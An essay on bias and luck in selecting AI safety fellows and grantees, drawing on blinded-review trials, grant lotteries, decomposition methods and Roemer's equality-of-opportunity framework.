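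| Name on the manuscript | Reviews | Reject | Major revision | Minor revision or accept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inoua | 101 | 65% | 25% | 10% |
| None | 110 | 48% | 28% | 24% |
| Smith | 102 | 23% | 19% | 59% |

The famous name helped more than the unknown name hurt, though both effects were large. Few reviewers can have known Smith personally, and their reviews were anonymous, so they could not expect favours in return. They probably assumed that a Nobel laureate's paper was good and read it with that expectation.

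The experiment used a single manuscript, and names might matter less for a paper that is obviously excellent or obviously bad. The two names may also suggest different ages and national backgrounds, so fame may not explain the whole gap. Reviewers can also partly offset the harm through their choice of what to review. When the invitation named Inoua, the people who agreed to review were milder, and the paper no longer did significantly worse than the anonymous version.

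### Five hundred papers at a computer science conference

Tomkins, Zhang and Heavlin (2017), in *Single versus Double Blind Reviewing at WSDM 2017*, randomly split a conference's reviewers into two halves and showed only one half who had written the papers. Two reviewers from each half scored each of the 500 papers. Tomkins and colleagues used the scores from reviewers who saw no names to estimate each paper's quality, then tested whether the other reviewers favoured certain authors more than that quality would explain.

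They found that the odds of a positive review were 1.63 times as high if a paper had a famous author, 1.58 times as high if it had an author from a top-50 university, and 2.10 times as high if it had an author at Google, Microsoft, Yahoo or Facebook. If a paper without these advantages had a 25% chance of a positive review, a famous author would raise it to about 35%, an author from a top-50 university to about 34%, and an author at one of those companies to about 41%. Papers with a female author seemed to do slightly worse when reviewers saw names, but the difference could easily have been chance.

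Stelmakh, Shah and Singh showed in *On Testing for Biases in Peer Review* (2019) that this method can find bias where there is none, because two reviewers' scores are a noisy measure of quality. Suppose half of the variation in such scores is noise, famous authors' papers deserve a 7 on average, and other papers deserve a 5. One paper from each group gets a 6. The famous author's paper was probably a little unlucky and the other a little lucky, so the best estimates of their real quality are 6.5 and 5.5. New reviewers who ignored the names would therefore tend to score the papers a point apart, and the test could mistake that gap for favouritism.

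In simulations by Stelmakh and colleagues, a test that should raise a false alarm at most 5% of the time did so at least half the time. They don't claim that the conference's reviewers were unbiased. Reviewers who could see names also favored papers from top institutions when bidding for papers to review, so they and the reviewers who couldn't see names may have liked the papers they reviewed for different reasons.

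### A trial that followed the papers for five years

Uchida (2025), in *What Do Blind Evaluations Reveal?*, avoided both problems in a study at a neuroscience conference. Each of 657 submissions went to two randomly chosen reviewers who saw the authors' names and two who didn't, and all four scored it from 1 to 10. Uchida compared the two groups' scores for the same submissions, and so didn't need to estimate true quality. The reviewers read two-page summaries, which are closer to fellowship applications than full papers are.

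| Applicant | Names shown | Names hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Student | 5.73 | 5.74 |
| Not a student | 6.26 | 5.92 |
| Institution outside the top 20 | 5.62 | 5.59 |
| Top-20 institution | 6.41 | 6.12 |

Hiding names cut the score gap between students and others by about two thirds and the gap between institutions by about a third. It did this by lowering the scores of senior applicants and those from top-20 institutions, while students' scores hardly changed. The institution result is less certain than the abstract suggests. After an adjustment for testing four traits, a change that large would occur about 18% of the time if blinding had no effect. For the student result, the figure is 7%.

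If the conference had used only the scores from reviewers who saw names, students would have been 12 percentage points less likely to get in than comparable non-students. With names hidden, the gap would have been one point. Hiding names would hardly have changed the gap between institutions at the conference's actual acceptance rate of about 61%, but at a rate of 30% it would have reduced that gap from 17 points to seven. Prestige may therefore matter more in selective competitions, though nobody has tested this at the roughly 5% acceptance rate of AI safety fellowships.

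Blind review would have replaced 30% of the accepted papers, but selection noise accounts for about 25 of those 30 percentage points. So if an applicant loses a place after a programme starts hiding names, the policy may not be the reason.

Blinding also didn't lower the quality of the work selected, at least as measured by citations. Five years later, the submissions that blind reviewers would have accepted had about as many citations as those that non-blind reviewers would have accepted. Uchida could rule out an average loss of more than five citations, compared with an average of about 26 per submission.

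To learn why names mattered, Uchida asked reviewers at the same conference in 2024 to predict citations, publication and the quality of each talk. Much of the preference for non-students came from reviewers expecting them to give better talks, and some came from mistaken beliefs about their papers. Neither explained the preference for top institutions, and reviewers may have just liked prestige. But about two thirds of the gap between institutions remained when names were hidden, so reviewers also rated the content of submissions from top institutions higher. A well-funded laboratory and an experienced supervisor could produce that difference between two equally able people.

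### Blinding at a funder

The Beckman Young Investigator award, for early-career chemists and life scientists, may be the most relevant case for AI safety funders. From the 2021 awards onward, applicants had to leave their name, gender and institution out of their first proposal. *Blinding reduces institutional prestige bias during initial review of applications* (Hultgren, Patras and Hicks, 2024) compares the results before and after this change. The top 25 institutions supplied about a third of applicants in both periods, but their share of awards fell from 75% to 45%. The shares of men and women didn't change noticeably.

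The fall is large, but the estimate is imprecise because there were only 38 awards before the change and 32 in the three years after it. A rough calculation puts the true drop anywhere between eight and 52 percentage points. The first stage also became easier as applications fell during the pandemic, and the share of applicants who went on to a full application rose from 30% to 42%. Based on these rates and the reported ratios, the chance of reaching a full application rose only from about 47% to 51% for applicants from top-10 institutions, but from about 21% to 37% for those outside the ranked institutions. An easier first stage alone probably wouldn't have helped the latter group so much more.

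However, the foundation hid applicants' biographical sketches and lists of other funding as well as their names. Reviewers had previously seen both the sketches and the lists. The foundation also told reviewers that it was studying prestige bias, which may have made them more careful. Hultgren and colleagues can show that these changes together were associated with a broader set of winners, but not which change was responsible.

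Evidence from machine learning also suggests prestige bias. *Does double-blind peer review reduce bias?* (2021) examined 5,027 papers from ICLR, which began hiding authors' names in 2018, and found that scores for the most prestigious authors fell after the change. This was also a before-and-after comparison in a fast-changing field. Not every study finds a clear effect, as the title of *Weak evidence of country- and institution-related status bias in the peer review* suggests. Prestige bias seems to be common, but its size varies a lot between settings.

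### When hiding the name loses something

Knowing which university an applicant attended can help a selector predict whether they will do good research, even after a work test. Suppose 40% of applicants from famous universities would do good research, compared with 20% of the others. Suppose also that 80% of the good researchers and 30% of the rest would pass a work test. Someone who passes then has a 64% chance of being good if they went to a famous university and a 40% chance if they didn't.

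With a better test, knowing the applicant's university helps much less. If the test passed 95% of good researchers and only 5% of the rest, an applicant who passed would have a 93% chance of being good if they came from a famous university and an 83% chance if they didn't. Blinding therefore reduces accuracy most when selectors have little other information, and improving the test is often an alternative to relying on the university. A better test is also fairer to people like Omar in the earlier example, who had the talent but not the opportunities. Even when a famous university is an accurate clue, using it rewards whatever got the applicant admitted there.

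Publication record was the most consistent predictor of fellows' later ratings at MATS, but a list of papers usually reveals who wrote them. A programme that removed the list to keep applicants anonymous would lose information about merit as well as prestige. Blinding can also hide disadvantage, because a selector who doesn't know that an applicant studied for eight hours a week around a warehouse job can't tell how fast they learned.

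A programme can get some of the benefits of both anonymity and track records by judging an anonymous work sample first and revealing the applicant's record later, much as the Beckman Foundation did. The order matters because selectors can't forget a famous name once they have seen it.

### The missing Black researchers

Blinding can only help people who apply. A 2026 open letter argues that AI safety has very few Black researchers, and that much of the reason is how people find their way into the field.

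| Premise | Evidence so far |
|---|---|
| Very few Black researchers work in AI safety | No good public count; only an upper limit for effective altruism |
| Funding depends on introductions and trust built in a few universities, forums and social circles | Most money goes to people whom grantmakers know or seek out, but nobody has published grants by race |
| Fellowships want a track record in a field that has hardly recruited at historically Black colleges | MATS's 2026 score cut the research grade by up to 40% for distant experience; no figures on recruitment |
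| "Culture fit" in hiring means knowing certain forum threads and thought experiments | Five of seven people interviewed on the hiring side described something similar |

The upper limit comes from the 2024 survey of effective altruism. About 75% of respondents identified as White, 10% as Asian and 5% with more than one group, which leaves about 10% for everyone else, including Black respondents. Comparing these shares with the US population would be misleading because the respondents live in many countries.

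The letter concludes that this can happen without anyone being prejudiced, as long as nobody checks where the money and mentoring go. Funders in other fields have also failed to check. The Beckman Foundation, for example, couldn't study how blinding affected applicants of different races because it hadn't collected data on race in the earlier years.

The shortage may well be partly a "pipeline" problem, meaning that unequal schooling and access to computer science degrees leave few Black students in a position to apply. A fellowship can't fix a country's schools. But this common explanation, which the letter's author used to believe, doesn't account for why qualified people don't apply, or why those who do are turned down.

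Suppose 4% of the people qualified for a fellowship are Black, but only 2% of applicants and 1% of fellows are. The pipeline explains why the first figure is 4% and not higher. The drop from 4% to 2% reflects who hears about the programme, who can afford it and who thinks it is for them. The field partly controls these factors, since it chooses where to recruit. The drop from 2% to 1% happens during selection and could reflect differences in experience as well as bias.

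One round is too small to settle this. If 2% of MATS's 2,203 applicants in summer 2026, or 44 people, had been Black, two or three of them would have received offers at the average success rate. Even-handed selection would still have a 27% chance of producing one offer or none. Over ten rounds of that size, we would expect about 25 offers, and 12 or fewer would be very unlikely. The letter asks readers to look at the last ten fellowship cohorts, which is about as much data as they would need.

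### Ranking the risks correctly

Some selectors also look at what applicants believe. MATS asked applicants in summer 2026 to rank risks from AI and scored each ranking from 0 to 100 on how closely it matched a reference ordering. MATS's *Do AI-safety engagement signals predict ranking?* compares these scores with mentors' choices.

| Agreement with the reference ordering | Average score | Applicants | Ranked by a mentor |
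|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest fifth | 40.5 | 449 | 3.8% |
| Second | 57.9 | 438 | 5.3% |
| Middle | 69.7 | 440 | 8.4% |
| Fourth | 81.2 | 449 | 10.5% |
| Highest fifth | 94.8 | 423 | 15.1% |

Mentors chose applicants in the top fifth of agreement scores about four times as often as those in the bottom fifth. The score's AUC for predicting selection was 0.646 among all applicants and 0.612 among those who reached mentors in the empirical track. The number of kinds of AI safety activity applicants had taken part in barely predicted selection (AUC 0.525), so the agreement score wasn't just a proxy for that number.

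MATS recommends keeping the question because it takes few resources and is effective. Rejecting the bottom fifth of applicants would save reading 449 applications. It would also exclude about 17 of the 189 people whom mentors ranked, compared with about 38 if a fifth of applicants were rejected at random.

But this only shows that the score predicts mentors' choices. Mentors belong to the field, and if they prefer people who think as they do, agreement will predict selection whether or not it predicts good research. Mentors' later ratings won't fully solve this, because two of the four things they rate are knowledge of AI safety and commitment to the mission. A fellow with an unorthodox view of the risks could do excellent experiments and still score lower on both. The evidence would be more convincing if agreement predicted how the finished work was judged by outside experts who didn't know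 the fellows' views.

### Knowledge or membership

Shared views can matter for the job. A researcher who has never thought about how an AI system might deceive its testers will probably design poor tests for deception. Motivation also matters because supervisors can't watch every choice a researcher makes. Someone who thinks the risks are trivial may also use their training to get a job making AI more powerful. For a grantmaker who decides which risks to work on, judging how important those risks are is most of the job.

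Asking people to rank AI risks is a poor test of their knowledge or motivation. Suppose Hana believes that governments' misuse of AI is a greater danger than losing control of it, but can explain exactly how a model might hide its abilities and how to detect this. Jonas has learned the standard ranking from a forum and can't explain any of it. A ranking question would favour Jonas, while asking both of them for the best argument for and against a particular risk would favour Hana. The desired answer would also be harder to guess, whereas anyone can look up the standard ranking.

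The same difference applies in interviews. The five people on the hiring side described values questions that tested which events candidates had attended, which programmes they had been in and whether they used the right terms. Such questions can reveal long-standing interest, but they mostly measure time spent in the community. A useful check is whether a newcomer could pass after a week of reading, in which case the employer could give everyone the reading list. A question tests membership if answering it takes years of attending events and the work doesn't require the answer.

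Experts also disagree about the risks. In February 2026, 59 people at an invitation-only meeting of leaders in the field gave a median estimate of a 25% chance of human extinction or permanent loss of power before 2100. O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026) suspected that a few powerful voices dominated public debate, so they surveyed more than 4,000 AI researchers for *What are AI researchers worried about?* Writing about the same survey in *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*, Karanam answers, "our survey suggests not".

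Neither group is a neutral judge, because people join AI safety out of worry and people who build AI for a living have reasons not to worry. The wider group could be wrong, and a safety organisation doesn't have to hire people who reject its purpose. But when thousands of knowledgeable people disagree with an ordering, a low score isn't good evidence that an applicant is ignorant.

### Who is believed

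In *Epistemic Injustice* (2007), the philosopher Miranda Fricker uses the term "testimonial injustice" for cases where a listener gives someone's word less credibility than it deserves because of prejudice about their identity. Her main example is Tom Robinson in *To Kill a Mockingbird*, a Black man whose true testimony a white jury refuses to believe. Sometimes the injustice comes earlier, when people don't ask for the opinion of someone they expect to be unreliable.

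Fricker distinguishes prejudices that follow people through many parts of life, such as racism, from narrower ones. Her example of a narrower one is a group of journal referees with a dogmatic prejudice against a research method. AI safety may have some of these narrower prejudices. One public health professional with more than 20 years' experience reports hearing from several people in the field that former government employees are too rigid and rule-bound for it. Some surely are, but assuming this about someone who has spent a career dealing with new outbreaks and missing data would be prejudice, because it would judge them by their group despite the evidence about them.

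Fricker's account is mainly about people who get too little credibility. José Medina, another philosopher, argues that giving some people too much credibility can also wrong others, because we judge speakers in comparison with each other. The blinding experiments support him, at least where places are limited. At the neuroscience conference, students got the same scores whether or not reviewers saw names, but students would have lost places when names were visible because reviewers then scored senior applicants higher.

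Fricker's definition covers only unfair hearings that involve prejudice, so it excludes honest mistakes. Elizabeth Anderson points out that injustice can arise even when every listener is fair. If listeners judge credibility by education or a standard way of speaking, and some groups have had less chance to acquire these, those groups will be believed less. This is closer to what the open letter describes. Asking interviewers to examine their own prejudices won't help much if the obstacle is a vocabulary that people can learn only once they are in the field.

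### Is AI safety too insular?

These habits would do less harm if applicants and ideas that one group rejected could easily find another audience. Critics say AI safety is too closely connected for that. In *Field-building and the epistemic culture of AI safety*, Shazeda Ahmed and colleagues (2024) argue that online forums and career advice, forecasting, research, and prize competitions reinforce each other because they both recruit people and produce knowledge. A student might find the field through a careers guide, learn its arguments on a forum and then win a prize judged by people from the same community.

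Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* adds that funders, researchers and company staff often live, work and socialise together in London and the San Francisco Bay Area. Transformer discloses that its own main funder is Coefficient Giving. The article gives examples of the harm this insularity might do. Researchers in language processing complain that newcomers to interpretability rediscover existing methods because they don't engage with the older field. Other critics fear that research on scheming, in which an AI system secretly pursues its own goals, is repeating the mistakes of 1970s work on ape language, in which a close-knit group of researchers saw what they hoped to see.

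People inside the field have two main defences: speed and the effort it takes to judge strangers. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the research group Apollo, told Transformer that even fast conferences take about three months, which at the frontier of AI is like three years elsewhere. Alex Altair, who recently chose members for a small research team, said it was much easier to take someone he already knew than to vet an unknown person from the internet.

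Speed is a reason to post work before review, but a group can do that and still seek outside criticism. Altair's reason is much the same as the one employers give for hiring through trusted references, and it has the same drawback for the field as a whole.

Insularity also makes agreement less informative. Suppose five mentors each have a 20% chance of misjudging an applicant. If their mistakes are independent, the majority will be wrong only about 6% of the time. If all five learned to judge from the same people and make the same mistakes, the majority will be wrong 20% of the time, and their judgment will look certain because they always agree.

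MATS tries to guard against this when it chooses mentors. For its winter 2024–25 programme, 87 people wanted to be mentors. Together they wanted 223 fellows, but MATS expected to take only 80. According to *MATS mentor selection*, it bases its choices on the opinions of experts with a range of perspectives within AI existential safety. That should protect minority views within the field, but experts from outside it have no obvious role.

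Some people in the field, interviewed for *Big Picture AI Safety* (2024), named insularity and a lack of independent thought among the movement's mistakes. The field's work is also becoming more visible to outsiders. By one count, in which a language model classified papers by title and abstract, safety papers rose from 0.3% of those accepted at three leading machine-learning conferences in 2019 to 8.3% in 2026. Some of these authors may be academics with no ties to the field's forums and funders, so the growth doesn't prove that insiders now submit to outside review. But it gives newcomers without those ties another way to be heard, and reviewers at conferences that hide authors' names are less likely to know which group a paper came from.

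## Separating the three causes

A conference that hides authors' names can measure how much names affect its own decisions. It is harder to explain why some people have far more reach than others, because that difference results from many decisions over many years, and merit, luck and privilege affect one another.

### How background leads to reach

Family background can affect someone's reach in at least three ways. Money gives people time to build skill. Relatives, schools and universities supply contacts, who pass on news and write references. Savings pay for more attempts to enter the field. Skill, contacts and attempts each raise the chance of a fellowship or job, and a position in the field then brings more skill, contacts and readers. Luck affects every step, including which supervisor has a free desk and who votes on a forum post in its first hour.

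Skill is a mediator between family wealth and being heard, meaning that wealth has part of its effect through skill. For example, parents' money can pay for two years of study that make someone a better researcher. Researchers usually deal with a confounder by comparing people who are alike on it, but doing the same with a mediator removes part of the effect they want to measure. A study that "controls for merit" by comparing only people with equally good publications could find that family wealth hardly matters, even if wealth determined who could afford to do publishable work.

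Controlling for skill is the right way to find out whether selectors treat equally skilled people alike, but researchers have to drop that control to measure how much background changes people's chances overall. Many disagreements about fairness come from using evidence about one of these questions to answer the other.

Luck and privilege also interact. Selection noise may be the same for everyone on each application, but someone who can afford to apply more often has more chances to get lucky. If selectors were perfectly consistent, an applicant who hadn't improved would gain nothing by reapplying. Reducing the noise would therefore also reduce the advantage of having savings. This is why someone's success can't be divided into fixed percentages of luck and privilege.

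### A six-point gap

Consider an invented field in which equal numbers of people with long and short financial runway try to succeed.

| | Long runway | Short runway |
|---|---|---|
| Share who are highly skilled | 60% | 30% |
| Success rate of the highly skilled | 16% | 13% |
| Success rate of everyone else | 6% | 3% |
| Overall success rate | 12% | 6% |

The overall rates follow from the other rows:

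long runway: 0.6 × 16% + 0.4 × 6% = 12%

short runway: 0.3 × 13% + 0.7 × 3% = 6%

At either level of skill, people with long runway succeed three percentage points more often, which accounts for three of the six points. The other three come from the difference in skill between the groups. The share of highly skilled people is 30 percentage points higher in the long-runway group, and being highly skilled raises the success rate by 10 points, which gives 0.3 × 10 = 3 points.

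Economists call this an Oaxaca-Blinder decomposition, after Ronald Oaxaca and Alan Blinder, who each published a version in 1973. Oaxaca used his to study the wage gap between men and women. The demographer Evelyn Kitagawa had invented the method in 1955. Economists usually call the part of the gap that comes from measured differences such as skill "explained", and the rest "unexplained". It isn't safe to assume that the explained part is justified or that the unexplained part is due to discrimination.

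The three explained points could have come about in two ways. Savings may have paid for study, so that half of the skilled people in the long-runway group would never have become skilled without them. Or conscientious people may both save more and study more, with the savings doing nothing for their skill. The table would be the same in either case. But if a funder gave money to people with short runway, more of them would become highly skilled in the first case and not in the second.

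Even if we knew that savings had paid for the skill, we couldn't tell from the data whether to count these three points as merit. As with Clara, whose parents paid for her two years of study, the answer depends on whether we want good work this summer or equal chances for equally gifted children.

The unexplained three points may arise because people with long runway make more attempts, know more insiders or are favoured by selectors. They could also come from a poor measure of skill. If runway made no difference at equal skill, and 20% of highly skilled people succeeded while nobody else did, the overall rates would still be 12% and 6%. But researchers can't see true skill, so they use a test that classifies 80% of people correctly.

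| | Long runway | Short runway |
|---|---|---|
| Success rate of those the test calls highly skilled | 17% | 13% |
| Success rate of everyone else | 5% | 2% |

This is almost the same as the original table, and it wrongly suggests an advantage of three or four points at equal skill. Fewer people in the short-runway group are highly skilled, so a larger share of those who pass the test do so by mistake. Stelmakh and colleagues found the same weakness in the conference study that used noisy scores to estimate paper quality.

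The split also has a single answer only because skill adds 10 points in both groups. If highly skilled people with short runway succeeded 11% of the time instead of 13%, the total gap would be 6.6 points. The part due to skill would be 3.0 points if we used the long-runway group's success rates to calculate the effect of skill, and 2.4 if we used the short-runway group's. Neither choice is more correct, so a careful study reports both.

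The same caution applies to real results. Stansbury and Rodriguez found that research records explained at most two fifths of the class gap in university rank. Some of that explained part may still be unfair, because well-connected co-authors and spare time also improve a research record.

### Effort, judged against people in the same position

Whether to count advantages that work through skill is a moral question. The economist John Roemer has developed an influential way to answer it, which *Equality of opportunity* (Roemer and Trannoy, 2013) explains. Circumstances are the things beyond a person's control that affect how well they do, such as their parents' education. A type is a group of people with the same circumstances. Effort covers the choices for which society holds people responsible. On this view, differences are unjust if they are due to circumstances and acceptable if they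 are due to effort.

Circumstances also shape effort. Clara studied for 4,000 hours and Omar for 800, but Omar had a warehouse job. Roemer compares people only with others of their own type, because nobody is responsible for belonging to a type whose members find it hard to study. If 800 hours puts Omar ahead of 90% of people with full-time jobs, and 4,000 hours puts Clara ahead of 60% of people whose parents pay their rent, Omar has made the greater effort.

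We can apply this to the six-point gap if runway depends only on family money. We rank 100 people from each group by effort and assume that those who try hardest are the ones who become highly skilled.

| Place in own group | Long runway | Short runway | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–30 | Skilled, 16% succeed | Skilled, 13% succeed | 3 points |
| 31–60 | Skilled, 16% succeed | Not skilled, 3% succeed | 13 points |
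| 61–100 | Not skilled, 6% succeed | Not skilled, 3% succeed | 3 points |

The average gap is 0.3 × 3 + 0.3 × 13 + 0.4 × 3 = 6 points. On Roemer's view, all six points are unequal opportunity, including the three that count as explained in the decomposition. Most of the injustice falls on the people in the middle, who would have become skilled if they had been born into the other group. But if some people have long runway because they lived frugally, their runway is partly a result of effort, and a researcher should define the types by parents' wealth rather than by runway.

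If one type does worse at every level of effort, the best policy under Roemer's rule is the one that gives that type the highest average outcome. Suppose one grant scheme would raise the two success rates to 14% and 7%, and another would change them to 11% and 8%. The second is better under this rule, because 8% is higher than 7%. A funder who only wants as many people as possible to succeed would choose the first, which has the higher average (10.5% compared with 9.5%). An AI safety funder might well choose the first too, since its grants are meant to reduce risks, not to equalise careers.

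Roemer and Trannoy's slides, *Inequality of Opportunity*, contrast two views of where responsibility begins. Ronald Dworkin and Marc Fleurbaey hold people responsible for their preferences, while G. A. Cohen and Roemer hold them responsible only for what they control. Someone from a poor family might never apply to a fellowship because they dislike anything that feels like an elite club. If they identify with that preference, Dworkin would probably hold them responsible for not applying. Cohen wouldn't, if growing up poor had caused the dislike. The economist François Bourguignon adds that a person's will may be a circumstance too. If it is, even Omar's place among people with full-time jobs is partly inherited.

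Rank within a type is also not merit in either sense used here. A high rank doesn't improve Omar's portfolio. It may be evidence about his expected contribution, because someone who outperforms others with the same constraints might do very well without them, but a selector would have to test that.

Roemer's simplest version treats every difference within a type as effort, including differences due to luck. Lefranc, Pistolesi and Trannoy (2006), in *Equality of opportunity and luck*, treat luck as a third factor. They argue that luck is compatible with equal opportunity if it is even-handed, meaning it doesn't depend on circumstances. A fellowship whose mentors make random mistakes would pass this test if the mistakes affected everyone equally. The whole system could still fail it if only some people could afford to apply again after a mistake.

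### How much of the inequality lies between types

Economists have turned Roemer's idea into an index of inequality of opportunity. They replace each person's outcome with the average for their type, which removes all differences within types, and then measure how much inequality is left:

index = inequality of the type averages ÷ inequality of the actual outcomes

In *Biases in inequality of opportunity estimates*, Moramarco, Brunori and Salas-Rojo (2024) calculated this for the earnings of Italians who had recently completed a PhD. They defined types by sex, area of origin, parental education and occupation. The Gini coefficient was 0.261 for actual earnings and 0.072 for the type averages, so about 28% of the inequality lay between types. Because everyone in the sample had a PhD, the index leaves out any effect of background on who completes one.

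The result depends heavily on how one measures inequality. In the invented field, the two groups' average success rates are 12% and 6%. The index is 0.0009 ÷ 0.0819 = 1.1% if we use variance, and 0.167 ÷ 0.91 = 18% if we use the Gini coefficient. Two researchers studying the same people could therefore report different results, one that runway accounts for 1% of the inequality in success and the other that it accounts for 18%. With a rare outcome such as a fellowship place, it is clearer to report the success rates as well, which here show that one group succeeds twice as often as the other.

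Ferreira and Gignoux explain in *The Measurement of Inequality of Opportunity* that the index is usually a lower bound because no dataset includes every circumstance. Differences in unrecorded circumstances, such as a parent's illness or a good local school, count as differences within a type. Recording more circumstances splits the types further, and the index then includes the differences between the new types. If we also counted skill in the invented field as a circumstance, the Gini version would rise from 18% to 37%.

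The true share of inequality due to unequal opportunity can be much higher than the lower bound. *Upper and lower bound estimates of inequality of opportunity* (2020) covers 24 European countries between 2005 and 2011. Its lower bounds reach at most 31% of total inequality, but its upper bounds reach 90.5%, a range wide enough to fit opposing views of how much opportunity matters.

Small samples can instead push the index up, as Brunori, Peragine and Serlenga point out in *Upward and Downward Bias When Measuring Inequality of Opportunity*. The averages of small groups differ by chance, and the index counts those differences as unequal opportunity. If MATS divided its 2,203 applicants into 50 types that made no difference to their chances, the index based on variance would still average about 2.2%, twice the real figure in the invented field. An index for a single fellowship round might therefore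 be too low because of missing circumstances, or too high because of chance.

### Designs that isolate one cause

The decomposition and the index only describe existing differences, so they cannot show what caused them. To identify a cause, researchers have to change one factor, preferably at random, and keep the rest the same.

| Design | What it isolates | What it can't show |
|---|---|---|
| Two independent panels judge the same applicants | Selection noise | Mistakes and prejudices that both panels share |
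| A lottery among near-equal candidates | What a place or grant does for someone's later career | What it does for people far from the cutoff |
| Random stipends | The effect of runway | The effects of contacts, schooling or nationality |
| Judges rate published work without seeing names | Reach beyond what quality predicts | Whether privilege helped the author produce good work |

Comparing two panels' decisions isolates noise only if the panels are of the same kind, as at NeurIPS. The Volkswagen Foundation, a German research funder, had some proposals judged both by other applicants and by a conventional panel. Eight out of ten proposals that the applicants recommended reached the panel's final stage. That is encouraging, but reaching the final stage is easier than winning a grant. The remaining disagreement also combines noise with any real difference in what applicants and panel members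 value.

### What grant lotteries have found

A lottery can show the effect of winning because winners and losers differ only by chance. The near-miss studies of Dutch and American scientists tried to approximate this by comparing people just above and just below a cutoff, but those above it may still have been slightly better.

The Health Research Council of New Zealand has used such a lottery since 2013. Reviewers draw up a shortlist, and the council picks the winners from it at random. *The impact of winning funding on researcher productivity* (Barnett, Blakely and colleagues, 2024) followed 88 researchers, some of whom had won, for an average of 3.8 years. Philip Clarke, a member of the team, told Oxford's Health Economics Research Centre that the results were inconclusive but that the study was an important proof of concept.

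The trial was too small to show whether winning makes much difference. If the two groups were about equal in size, a trial of 88 people can reliably detect only differences of about 0.6 standard deviations or more. A difference of 0.6 would put the average winner ahead of 73% of the losers. A grant could have a smaller effect than that and still be well worth its cost.

The British Academy, which funds the humanities and social sciences in the UK, is running a larger trial. Since 2022, its fellows have checked whether each small-grant application is good enough, and a draw has chosen among those that pass. According to the Academy's *Partial randomisation trial extended after diversity of applicants and award holders increases* (2025), about 60% pass, and the latest round had over 1,100 applications. That puts roughly 660 people in the draw, enough to detect a difference of just over 0.2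 standard deviations. The grants last up to two years, so the Academy extended the trial to 2028 to leave time to measure results.

The trial has already produced evidence about who applies. After the change, the share of applicants who were of Asian or Asian British heritage went from 13% to 19%, and their share of awards went from 11% to 17%. Both shares increased by six percentage points, so the lottery seems to have changed who applied much more than how well those applicants did. This fits an analysis of earlier rounds, reported by Campus Morning Mail, which found that random allocation would not have changed the distribution of awards by gender, ethnicity, institution or geography.

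The two-point gap between applications and awards also remained. A fair draw can favour someone only by chance, so if the gap is real, it must arise when fellows decide which applications are good enough. The fellows may be biased, or the applications may differ in quality for reasons such as how much time and support applicants had.

More people might have applied anyway because research money was becoming scarcer. Thomas, Barnett and Emond (2025) checked this in *Did the switch to using partial randomisation at The British Academy change...* by comparing the scheme with two of the Academy's fellowships before and after the switch. They attribute about 500 extra applicants a year to the switch, with a disproportionate rise among Asian and British Asian researchers. They can't tell whether people applied because they trusted a draw more than a panel or because they thought their odds had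 improved.

Lotteries can also test whether a panel chooses better than chance. In the Volkswagen Foundation's "Experiment!" programme, which funded risky ideas in science and engineering, staff shortlisted 80 to 120 proposals per round. From 2017, a jury that didn't know the applicants' names picked the best 15 to 20, and the foundation then drew the same number again from a drum containing all the proposals the jury considered fundable. In *Everyone is equal in the lottery drum*, an article for the foundation, Knoke reports that 60% of projects in each group led to publications. DORA's *Insights on Partial Randomization in Research Funding* (2025) reports that patents and career effects were also similar.

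This suggests, though only weakly, that the jury couldn't do much better than chance at choosing among proposals it had already found good enough. If each group had about 60 projects, the real publication rates could differ by up to about 18 percentage points in either direction. The lottery also included the jury's own favourites. If they made up a third of the entries, they would on average also make up a third of the lottery winners, which would hide a third of any real difference. Because the foundation compared only funded projects, the programme can't show how a grant affected the people who won one.

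These lotteries can be unfair to the best applicants. *A Principled Approach to Randomized Selection under Uncertainty* (2025) points out that a draw among everyone above a threshold can fund one proposal and reject another that is clearly better. This is a good reason to limit the draw to candidates whom reviewers can't tell apart. A fellowship with 126 places could offer 106 to its highest-ranked applicants and fill the other 20 by lottery from the next 40. If the ranking at that point is mostly noise, the fellowship loses very little by choosing at random.

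A precise estimate would take several rounds, however. One round with 20 winners and 20 losers would leave a margin of error of about 31 percentage points on how much a place raises someone's chance of later working in the field. Ten rounds would narrow this to about 10 points. Several fellowships could reach that precision sooner by pooling their results.

A lottery at the end of selection also can't help people who never applied. In *Lottery before peer review is associated with increased female representation*, Luebber, Krach and colleagues (2025) studied a German foundation that held its draw before peer review. In 2024, 6,033 people submitted a short outline, which took about six hours to prepare. The foundation drew 500 and asked only them for a full proposal, which took about 39 hours. Reviewers then chose 152 projects. Women's share of applicants rose from 40.8% in 2022 to 45.1% in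 2024, and their share of awards rose from 38.0% to 47.4%.

The 2022 round had been first come, first served, which may have put off people with little free time. So the figures don't show that a lottery attracts more women than ordinary peer review. But holding a draw before the stage that takes the most work does reduce the hours people spend on failed applications, and those hours are hardest to spare for people whose money will soon run out.

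### Random income for artists

No AI safety funder seems to have tested the effect of runway by giving money at random, but Ireland has done so for artists. The government chose 2,000 recipients at random from more than 8,000 eligible applicants and paid them each €325 a week for three years. Some of the applicants who weren't chosen served as a control group.

After two years, recipients of Ireland's basic income for artists were spending 11 more hours a week on their art than the control group and producing more work, according to the Government of Ireland's *Basic Income for the Arts*. *What happens when you give artists free money?* (Sanders and Piggott, 2026) reports that they also earned about €500 a month more from art and about €280 less from other jobs. Recipients were chosen at random, so thrift or talent can't explain these differences.

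The trial's payments gave recipients more time for creative work, but recipients were no more likely than the control group to apply for arts funding, take up residencies or do unpaid work in the arts. If the same were true in AI safety, runway would help people mainly by giving them time to build skills, and less by letting them make more attempts. However, artists with a guaranteed €325 a week may have less need for grants, while a newcomer to AI safety has to win a place somewhere. The trial also measured how much art people made and sold, not how good it was.

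A similar trial in AI safety could distinguish between the two explanations for skill in the invented field. A funder would give a randomly chosen half of a group of people with little savings enough money to live on for a year. If savings build skill, the share of highly skilled people in the funded half should rise from 30% towards 60%. If savings and skill are correlated only because conscientious people have both, the share should stay at 30%.

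Such a trial could be small if it measured skill directly. With an accurate test, about 42 people in each half would be enough to reliably detect a rise from 30% to 60% in the share who pass. Detecting a rise in the success rate from 6% to 12% would take about 360 in each half. A funder should therefore measure what people can do at the end of the year as well as whether they eventually get a job. People who didn't receive money would have to take the test too, and paying them to do so would help. Ireland paid participants hundreds of euros to fill in surveys, and very few dropped out.

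### Rating the work again without names

A writer can reach more people than the quality of their work would predict. To measure this, researchers could collect forum posts by well-known and little-known writers, remove the names, and ask several judges to rate the posts' quality. If posts rated 7 averaged 200 karma when the author was well known and 40 when the author wasn't, the judges' view of quality couldn't explain the fivefold difference.

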